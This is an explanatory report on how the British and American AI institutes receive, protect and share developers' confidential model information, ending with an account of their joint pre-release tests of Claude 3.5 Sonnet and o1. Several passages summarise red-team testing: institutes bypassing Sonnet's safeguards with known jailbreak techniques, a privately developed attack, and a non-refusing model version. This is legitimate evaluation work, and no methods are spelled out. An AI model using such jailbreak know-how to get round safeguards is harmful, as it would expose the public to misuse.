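# Sharing confidential frontier model information among allied governments' AI institutes

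## The institutes and what developers give them

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their public release. Developers give these institutes access and information that almost no one else gets, such as access to unreleased models and explanations of the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Other governments want this confidential information too, because people all over the world use the same few models. Whether they get it depends on what the developer has agreed to, the law of the country that holds the information, and relations between the governments.

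### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. Later that month a minister told the UK Parliament that its staff were concentrating on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In June 2023 the department that later housed the institute employed a single AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By October 2026 the institute had over a hundred technical experts, according to Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

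Sources differ on where UK AISI sits in government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. In July 2026 the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. Two days later, in the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, it named the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines the Prime Minister's office with core Cabinet Office functions. The move appears to have taken effect, since the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). However, the footer on the institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's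 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), posted on 30 November, still lists the institute as part of DSIT.

The American institute has had three names. The Commerce Department created it as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The institute has remained throughout within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

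In practice the lines of authority may be less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

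Developers don't need permission from either institute to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The American center works through voluntary agreements, and Congress has not written its responsibilities into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). The White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (August 2026). *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, contrasts such institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from developers and penalise those who break the EU's AI Act.

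Developers give access voluntarily, so one that doubts an institute's ability to keep secrets can share less with it next time. The institutes therefore have a practical reason to care how much damage a leak could do, which varies greatly with the kind of information.

### What developers hand over

Test results are generally the least sensitive kind of information. A result may be a score, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed, or a written finding. If a result leaks before the model's release, it hurts the developer first, because rivals learn how strong the model is and where it falls short. A finding that spells out a working method of attack is far more dangerous than a score, because it would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model until the developer fixed the vulnerability. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, according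 to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 systems.

The next form of access is an interface through which testers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Someone who stole an institute's login could use such a model before its release, and a competitor could collect its answers and train a rival system on them. The developer can cut off the account once it notices. The harm beyond the company would depend on the model. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking abilities, The Daily Signal reported, and a stolen login to a model like that would endanger many computer networks.

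Developers also supply versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST says happens frequently. Testers need these versions because an ordinary model may refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out, and they learn little about its ability from a refusal. If outsiders gained access to one, the main victims would be members of the public, since the model would help anyone who asked. The risk is clearest in biology. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet.

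Safeguard designs are more sensitive because they apply to products people already use. They include what a filter looks for, the confidence level at which it blocks an answer, and which requests go to a human reviewer. An attacker without this knowledge has to probe by trial and error, which can take a long time. UK AISI found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart. A leaked design would spare attackers some of that effort. Closing an account would not help, and the developer might have to rebuild the safeguard while attackers already used what they knew.

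Internal security information describes how the developer protects itself, including which employees can access its most valuable files, how it monitors for intruders, and which known weaknesses it has not yet fixed. A leak would directly harm the developer. It could also indirectly harm many others, because a thief would want this information mainly to reach the model itself.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most sensitive of all. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. It loses an asset that was very expensive to make, its home government may lose a technical lead, and the public loses whatever protection the safeguards gave. An institute can do most testing without holding the weights,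 since an interface is enough for asking questions and setting tasks. But the OECD essay argues that thorough evaluation may need more, and it distinguishes "black-box" access, to a model's answers alone, from "white-box" access, to its inner workings. A developer can offer some white-box access on its own machines, though this takes it more work.

This ranking is only approximate. A detailed account of a successful attack counts as a test result, but it could do more harm than a login to a mediocre model. It also matters who else in government sees the material. Evaluators from other parts of the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department and the National Security Agency among the founding members of a taskforce that the center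 convenes. UK AISI has similar ties to the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. A developer that deals with one institute is therefore often dealing with several agencies before any foreign government is involved.

Institutes that work together risk exposing their own secrets, chiefly private test sets, even if they share no developer's information. UK AISI wrote two collections of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. If the questions leaked, they could end up in the training data for new models. Scores would then rise whether or not the models had become more capable, and the institute would have to write new questions and find new experts to answer them. UK AISI also withholds the details of its most dangerous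 tasks, because a realistic test of whether a model can help build a weapon is itself informative to someone who wants to build one.

### Three routes to a second government

Announcements about governments "sharing information" on AI often leave open which of three arrangements they mean. The difference lies mostly in who decides.

Under parallel access, the developer deals with each institute directly, and neither institute has to pass the model to the other. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have agreements with CAISI that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported were continuing under updated terms. Both have also signed memoranda with the British government that include commitments to work with UK AISI, according to the institute's review of its year. The developer decides separately what to give each institute, so it may give one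 a version without safeguards and the other an ordinary login or nothing.

Onward sharing happens when an institute passes a developer's information, or findings drawn from it, to another government. UK AISI would be doing this if it sent Canada's institute its findings on an unreleased model under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The partnership promises more sharing of information on frontier AI risks and capabilities, but this general promise does not establish that any developer's secrets have been shared, since the two institutes can discuss risks using only published material and their own research. The institute decides whether to share onward, within any limits it accepted when it received the information, and the developer has to trust a government with which it may have no agreement.

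The third route is joint testing of a model that anyone can already obtain. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released, and published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This work doesn't need the developer's consent and exposes none of its secrets, though the institutes may have to show each other their private tests. It was also the easiest way to begin. When the two governments signed their first agreement on AI testing in 2024, they planned a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.

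The two institutes' joint tests of unreleased models later in 2024 involved both confidential access and cooperation between governments. It is not clear from the word "joint" how much each institute showed the other.

### Why a second government wants the information

The leading closed models, whose weights are kept private, come mostly from American companies, but people use them everywhere. According to UK AISI, more than a third of British citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A model that helps criminals break into computers will help them break into British hospitals as readily as American ones. Narayan made a version of this argument in London in October 2026, saying that many of AI's new problems extend far beyond Britain's borders and that no country could deal with them alone.

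Timing matters as much as reach. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. A government that learns of a jump in this ability before a model's release can warn the operators of important networks and start repairs. If it has to wait for the public launch, attackers get the model the same day.

The British institute could in principle rely on findings published by the developer or by CAISI, the American center. But published results leave out the most sensitive details and cover what someone else chose to test, which may not include how a model behaves with British systems or British law. CAISI's publishing has also been unreliable. In August 2026, ABC News reported, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The center still issues guidance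 on how to run tests, but an ally cannot learn from that what a particular model can do.

The government that shares can also gain. UK AISI has several times the American center's budget, and a second team with its own methods may catch what the first one missed. The institutes could also divide the work by subject. That might suit developers, who would otherwise face similar requests from a growing number of governments. In 2024, UK AISI said that one aim of an international network of institutes was to make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries.

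But every additional recipient is another place from which a secret can leak. The governments' interests also do not fully coincide. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's tasks. In the same speech, Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary. An American official might reasonably wonder whether a finding passed to London as a security warning would be used as evidence for a British law, and a developer might wonder the same before agreeing to give London access. British access was in doubt by September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' newest models.

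## How developers consent to their information being shared

A developer that lets an institute test its model has not necessarily agreed to let the institute share its findings with another government. Consent to access covers who may use the model, which version they may use and for how long. Onward sharing requires a separate decision about which other government may receive information, how detailed it may be, and whether that government may pass it on. A company might allow UK AISI to tell the US government that a model did poorly on hacking tests, but not to explain how the model's filters work.

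An institute can share some of what it holds without the developer's permission. UK AISI wrote its own private test sets, so it can decide alone whether to show them to its US counterpart. Findings are less clear-cut, because the institute writes them but they describe a product that the company may not have announced yet. Who controls them depends on the terms on which the developer gave access.

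### The memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Such memoranda record the parties' intentions and usually have no legal force. Public accounts of this one differ in how much sharing they describe. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists plans for a shared approach to testing, possible staff exchanges, and an exchange of information "across the breadth of their activities". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* specifies that this information would include "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice on the British institute's website, goes further and includes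 an agreement to "share model access".

Sharing access would be a much bigger step than sharing results. It could mean that UK AISI lets American staff use a login it received from a developer, or only that the two institutes ask the developer for access together. The British summary does not mention sharing access, and the one joint test it includes was to be on a public model. But the summary covers only "key elements" of the memorandum, and the full text does not appear to be public, so it is hard to know which version is right.

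The summary does set an important limit, which is that the institutes are to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The word "contracts" matters most to developers. If UK AISI had promised a company to keep its findings confidential, the British government could not cancel that promise by making a different one to the United States, because the company was not a party to the memorandum. It would still need the company's permission to share the findings. The memorandum gave officials a channel and political backing for exchanging information they were already free to exchange. Statutes that protect company secrets set further limits.

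Developers knew that governments wanted to compare findings. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies at a session on testing. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would ensure that models developed in their own countries were tested. They planned to share the outcomes with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also made information exchange with international partners one of the institute's three functions. But a company's presence at Bletchley is weak evidence of consent, because the sentence about sharing outcomes describes what governments planned to do, and "appropriately" leaves a company plenty of room to object.

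Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025). When details are too sensitive to publish, the companies are to share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home government is that of the United States. The word "including" allows them to treat the British government as a trusted actor too, but does not require it. The passage does not specify whether a home government may pass the details on.

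### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024

The first known case of onward sharing came less than three months after the memorandum. Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and UK AISI sent its test results to US AISI. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and in the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*.

The two documents describe the hand-over in nearly the same words. Anthropic "provided" the model to UK AISI for testing, so it clearly consented to that access. According to both, UK AISI passed its results to US AISI under a memorandum of understanding that the two institutes' partnership had "made possible". Neither document states that Anthropic permitted this sharing or gives any terms for such permission.

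It's unclear which memorandum Anthropic meant. The April memorandum is the natural candidate, and the supplement's reference at that point leads to the Commerce Department's announcement of it. But a memorandum that the partnership "made possible" could also be a later document, perhaps one Anthropic was a party to. If Anthropic meant the April memorandum, the permission must have come from elsewhere, either from its terms with UK AISI or from separate consent.

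Anthropic very probably agreed to the hand-over. It announced the hand-over itself on launch day, in a passage about its commitment to safety, which it would have been unlikely to do if its secrets had been sent abroad without permission. This is an inference, and it shows only that Anthropic approved by the time of the launch, not whether it had agreed in advance or whether its approval covered later models.

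US AISI had no announced agreement with any developer at that point. The British therefore seem to have given the American government test results on an American company's model before, or just after, its release. This reversed the plan at Bletchley, which was for the home government to test models and then inform its allies.

UK AISI shared its results with US AISI. Nothing in Anthropic's documents suggests that US AISI also received a login to the model or a description of its safeguards. It is unknown how detailed the shared results were. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that UK AISI would publish some of its results later, so US AISI may have seen more than the public would.

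The results could also be limited by the testers' access to the model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as the launch announcement, argues that UK AISI probably got only "maximally shallow access". It reasons that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any, and that Anthropic described its techniques for getting around the model's refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the concern is sound. Anthropic itself warned in the supplement that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. If UK AISI tested only the ordinary version, even the full results could have led US AISI to underestimate the model.

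This was also an easy case for the developer. Anthropic had classed the model at level 2 on its own safety scale, meaning it saw no risk of catastrophic harm. A company has little to lose when one government tells an allied one that a model is not especially dangerous. The episode is a poor guide to what a developer would allow if tests found something that could delay a launch.

### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

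Two months later, on 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it its own direct access to their major new models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, mentions Britain in one sentence, about US AISI's plan to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners at the U.K. AI Safety Institute".

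The institutes could hardly have prepared feedback together without discussing what they had found, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have expected some exchange between them. It's less clear how much sharing the companies had agreed to. They may have allowed US AISI to send its findings to its UK counterpart, or expected each institute to rely on its own access and compare only conclusions. In October, according to NIST, both institutes had access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a joint test and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release.

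The American terms changed under the Trump administration. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, formerly US AISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said they built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also had new terms. The agreements' purposes now included giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An official with that aim might see an ally with its own AI companies partly as a competitor.

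A developer that agrees to give CAISI access can now be agreeing to share information with much of the American government. CAISI chairs the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which US AISI set up in November 2024. Its founding members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST reported that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The members carry out joint risk assessments and simulated attacks. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, TRAINS itself would evaluate companies' models, while NIST says only that evaluators from across government "may participate" and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

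This affects sharing in both directions. If UK AISI passes a finding to CAISI, it could reach several other agencies, including intelligence agencies, unless the terms prevent it. A developer asked to approve the transfer would want to know that. In the other direction, CAISI may do some of its testing in classified settings. Once the US government has classified a finding, sending it to London requires authorisation from American officials as well as the developer's consent. The most informative findings are likely to come from models with reduced or removed safeguards, so they would be the most useful to an ally, and a developer would have the most reason to keep them from spreading.

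The May 2026 announcement names no foreign partner, and every listed member of TRAINS is a US federal body. The August 2024 announcement, by contrast, named UK AISI. But a press release leaves out most of an agreement's terms, and the administration had not turned against cooperation with Britain as such. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) credited UK AISI as CAISI's partner in work on the two companies' systems. The new agreements may permit sharing with Britain, forbid it, or leave it to be decided case by case.

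Microsoft avoids the question of consent to sharing by making separate agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, which it announced together. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, CAISI and the company will develop methods, datasets and workflows for probing how AI systems fail or invite misuse. The British agreement covers tests of high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, as well as research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives a similar account. Neither page mentions the two institutes passing Microsoft's information to each other.

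Anthropic has also dealt with other governments separately. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute, agreeing to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました*, 2025). This falls well short of promising access to unreleased models. UK AISI could not assume that the agreement allowed it to send the Japanese institute its findings on a new Claude model.

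### Which agreements are public

Most of the documents that would answer these questions are not available. No text appears to be public for the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, their updated versions, or CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that the administration had not disclosed the details. The terms on which UK AISI received Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and the terms of its 2026 agreement with Microsoft also appear to be unpublished.

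Some broader agreements between Britain and AI companies are public in full, including the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, signed it in February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research and the economy. One paragraph commits the two sides to continue their research, through UK AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not mention other governments. It is voluntary and not legally binding, but it is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate contract on access and confidentiality. If such a contract exists, any rule on sharing Anthropic's information with other governments would most likely be there.

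There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A full agreement might reveal which version of a model an institute receives, or how it connects to the company's computers. But publishing the clause on whether findings may go to an allied government would give away little that an attacker could use. If that clause stays secret, neither the British Parliament nor Congress can easily tell whether an institute that fails to warn an ally was forbidden to share the findings or chose not to.

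### How well voluntary consent protects each side

A developer's main protection is that it can refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in September 2026, when it declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer can also limit the access it gives, for instance by offering only the ordinary version of a model or a few days of access.

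Developers also have some protection when institutes publish results. According to techUK's (2024) summary, UK AISI's early policy was to publish only selected results and restrict proprietary and security-sensitive material. When institutes send a company their findings before release, as they did with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company can correct mistakes and point out secrets. It's unclear whether the company can insist on deletions or block a report.

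These protections work much better before a developer shares information than afterwards. A developer that regrets sharing can withhold its next model, but it can't take back what foreign officials have already learned. If its only agreement is a non-binding memorandum, it may also have no contract to enforce and would have to rely on the law of confidentiality.

Developers also don't always consent as freely as they appear to. Governments are large customers, and a company that hopes to sell to one may find it hard to refuse that government's testers. The published British memorandum with Anthropic covers both research with UK AISI and plans for AI in public services, although it states that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions. A developer's home government can also press it not to share, so the agreement of the developer and the institute may not be enough. *US reverses course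 on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, and that it had reversed this request by October.

Voluntary consent protects the institutes less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned in November 2026 that the goodwill on which UK AISI relies was "no longer certain". This reliance endangers its independence, most visibly when it has bad news to share. Suppose UK AISI discovers, a week before a launch, that a simple trick defeats a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. It would tell the developer, which has good reason to want the flaw fixed. Telling CAISI would be harder. If the terms require permission, UK AISI has to ask the company that the finding embarrasses. Even if they don't, it may worry that the company will offer less access next time.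 It could delay the warning or soften it so much that it is of little use to CAISI.

There is no public evidence that UK AISI has ever done this, but such restraint would be hard to detect because outsiders see neither the full reports nor the terms. The institute does publish unwelcome findings, such as the vulnerabilities it found in every system's safeguards. This is some evidence of independence, but a finding about so many systems does little to embarrass any one company. A report to an allied government about one named model, shortly before its launch, would strain the institute's relationship with the developer far more.

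A developer could reduce this strain by giving permission in advance. When it first grants access, it might agree that UK AISI may send serious findings to CAISI within a fixed number of days, while keeping the right to remove details of its safeguards. The institute would then not have to ask for permission when the company least wants to give it. The published memorandum with Anthropic contains no such clause.

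## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. In June, US AISI had received only UK AISI's results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in these tests both institutes worked with the models themselves. They published a long technical report on each test, so outsiders can see much of what each institute did and some of what they exchanged.

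### How the tests worked

The developer first gave the institutes access to the model for a limited period. According to US AISI and UK AISI's report on Sonnet, staff then ran early versions of their tests on a "development set", a separate group of practice tasks, and read the results by hand. They were looking for faults unrelated to the model's ability, such as a confusing instruction or a broken software tool, which can make a capable model fail. They fixed the faults they found, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model.

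Problems remained after the full run of the o1 test, according to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), so staff went back to the practice tasks, reduced the number of faults and ran everything again. OpenAI also received the findings before release.

The public had to wait longer for the findings. The institutes published those on Sonnet on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and those on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published at the launch of the upgraded Sonnet, mentions the joint test but gives none of the institutes' results. OpenAI (2024) also gave no results in the o1 system card, its safety report at launch, and noted only that the institutes had tested "a version" of the model.

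Neither technical report gives the length of access, but the Sonnet report describes the tested version as "released on October 10", 12 days before the public release. If the institutes received it that day, they had less than two weeks to run their tests and report to Anthropic. The date could also be when Anthropic finished that version, or a mistake.

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the tools it could use. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of turns.

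The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and the main score was the share of challenges it solved at least once. This measure is sensible because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

Both institutes compared each new model with models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early public version of o1). They compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. This gave a rough idea of how much each new model would add to what criminals could already use.

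### Which institute held what

US AISI relied largely on public benchmarks, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI had more tests of its own.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cybench, 40 public challenges from professional competitions | 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private |
| Biology | Five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions | Findings not published |
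| Software and AI development | Tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | 14 types of task, some of them public |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with public attacks and one private attack from UK AISI | HarmBench, a private set of requests for help with crime, and a partly private set for agents, with public and private attacks |
| Special model access (Sonnet only) | A non-public version that did not refuse harmful requests | Not disclosed |

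Money probably explains part of this difference. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that UK AISI had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, and private tests are expensive because experts have to write them. Experts from inside and outside UK AISI wrote its 32 private hacking challenges.

The institutes' public summaries slightly overstate how private the British tests were. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the matching page on o1 both describe the British software and reasoning tasks as "privately developed". According to the technical reports, UK AISI adapted just over half of these task types from METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced models, and some were publicly available. The hacking challenges were kept more private.

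UK AISI used both public and private hacking challenges, so it could check whether Sonnet's score partly reflected memory of its training data. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges, which could mean it had seen some of the public ones before. The difference was small enough that UK AISI kept its overall conclusions. US AISI used only public challenges, so it could not make this comparison.

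### What "joint" meant

The summaries describe the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". A trade news report, MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), called the testing "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks. This was mostly fair, because each institute ran its own tests and wrote its own sections of the reports. They also used different names for the attacks they tried on Sonnet's safeguards. Both exercises relied mainly on parallel access, since both institutes could use the model and neither depended on the other's findings.

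But the two institutes did cooperate on method. According to the reports, both used the same basic agent design with small changes. US AISI adapted two of its public benchmarks to run on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. It also matched its hacking challenges to UK AISI's list of hacking skills, so readers could see where the two institutes' tests overlapped.

UK AISI also shared some confidential material with US AISI. US AISI's attacks on Sonnet's safeguards included a private one that UK AISI had developed for the June version, based on a publicly known technique, and a public one that UK AISI had modified. The private attack was UK AISI's own secret, so sharing it was different from passing on information that Anthropic had supplied. It was still sensitive for Anthropic because it worked on a product that people were already using.

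US AISI and UK AISI must have discussed at least some of their findings before publication, because they describe working together on the "interpretation of findings", which would be hard to do without seeing any of them. This does not show that each institute saw everything the other had.

The reports don't reveal whether the institutes exchanged raw transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a test. With UK AISI's transcripts, US AISI could have checked whether the model or a broken tool caused a failure. The reports also don't reveal whether US AISI saw the 32 private hacking challenges. US AISI might have needed only the scores and a short description, and UK AISI had good reason to show the challenges to as few people as possible.

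The most important unknown is whether UK AISI shared its unpublished biology findings with US AISI. Without them, US AISI had to judge the models' biological abilities mainly from public multiple-choice questions. Sending them to US AISI would have been the kind of onward sharing that a developer would care about most. The reports are consistent with either possibility, and they don't describe the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the institutes to compare findings.

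It's also unclear whether the two institutes had the same access. US AISI had an unreleased "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet, which did not refuse harmful requests. US AISI used it to grade the ordinary version's answers, because a model that refuses harmful requests might also refuse to grade harmful text. The report doesn't mention UK AISI having this version, but UK AISI may have had it and not needed to mention it.

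### What the institutes found about Sonnet

The upgraded Sonnet was roughly as good at hacking as the models already public, and somewhat better at software and reasoning tasks. The table shows the scores in per cent, with a dash where the report gives no score.

| Test of Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges | 32.5 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
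| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 90 | 82 | – | 52 |
| UK: hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36 | 29 | – | 0 |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57 | 46 | – | 22.5 |
| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | – | 48 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 29 | – | 35 |

Small differences in the hacking scores mean very little. In the American test, the upgraded Sonnet's 32.5% was 13 challenges out of 40, one fewer than a score of 35%. In the British test, it solved five of 14 challenges at the apprentice level, which UK AISI defined as the skill of someone with one to three years of professional experience, and the June version solved four.

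For the machine-learning test, US AISI asked the model to improve the quality or speed of a working but mediocre machine-learning program. A score of 0% means no improvement, and 100% matches the best result people had achieved. The report contains errors in the other models' scores. Its list of main findings gives the best comparison model 48%, but its detailed results give 46%. It lists GPT-4o's average as 22.5%, but GPT-4o's scores on the individual tasks average 34%. Neither error changes which model came first, and US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June version.

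UK AISI also retested Sonnet on hacking challenges it had failed, this time with testers giving it hints or correcting it when it went off course. In one challenge with three weaknesses, Sonnet consistently found two of them, but even with more hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the hardest part. In another, it could not write a working attack even after the testers had given it the right strategy and part of the code. These results are useful because a model that fails alone might need only a little help to succeed, and in these challenges Sonnet needed a lot.

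In biology, US AISI found that Sonnet did much worse than human experts on questions about DNA cloning, laboratory procedures and scientific figures. It was about as good as the experts at reading tables. When given software tools, it did slightly better than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The questions covered ordinary research, and US AISI acknowledged that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons.

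Both institutes found that people could get round Sonnet's safeguards with known techniques, as they could with other models at the time. The institutes' tests overlapped closely only in this area. Both used harmful requests from the same three HarmBench categories and tried the private British attack, but UK AISI recorded whether the model complied, while US AISI scored how helpful its answer was from 1 to 5. They reached the same conclusion, so the result is unlikely to have come from one institute's way of grading.

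Some outsiders drew stronger conclusions than the institutes did. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, an article by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in the biology and safeguard results that raised "alarming questions" about AI safety. The institutes warned against taking their preliminary findings as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had tested only the safeguards built into the model, and a company has other ways to prevent misuse, such as closing accounts. Anthropic classed the upgraded Sonnet at level 2 on its own safety scale, as it had the June version.

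### What they found about o1

The results for o1 were more mixed. For models other than o1 and the best comparison model, the British software and reasoning averages in this table come from adding up the report's scores for each type of task.

| Test of o1 | o1 | Upgraded Sonnet | o1-preview | June Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking challenges | 45 | 35 | 35 | 32.5 | 27.5 |
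| UK: hacking, "technical non-expert" level | 79 | 90 | – | – | – |
| UK: hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36 or 46 | 46 | – | – | – |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 48 | 49 | 49 | 30 | 24 |
| UK: software engineering | 50 | 67 | 58 | 55 | – |
| UK: general reasoning | 57 | 50 | 58 | 39 | – |

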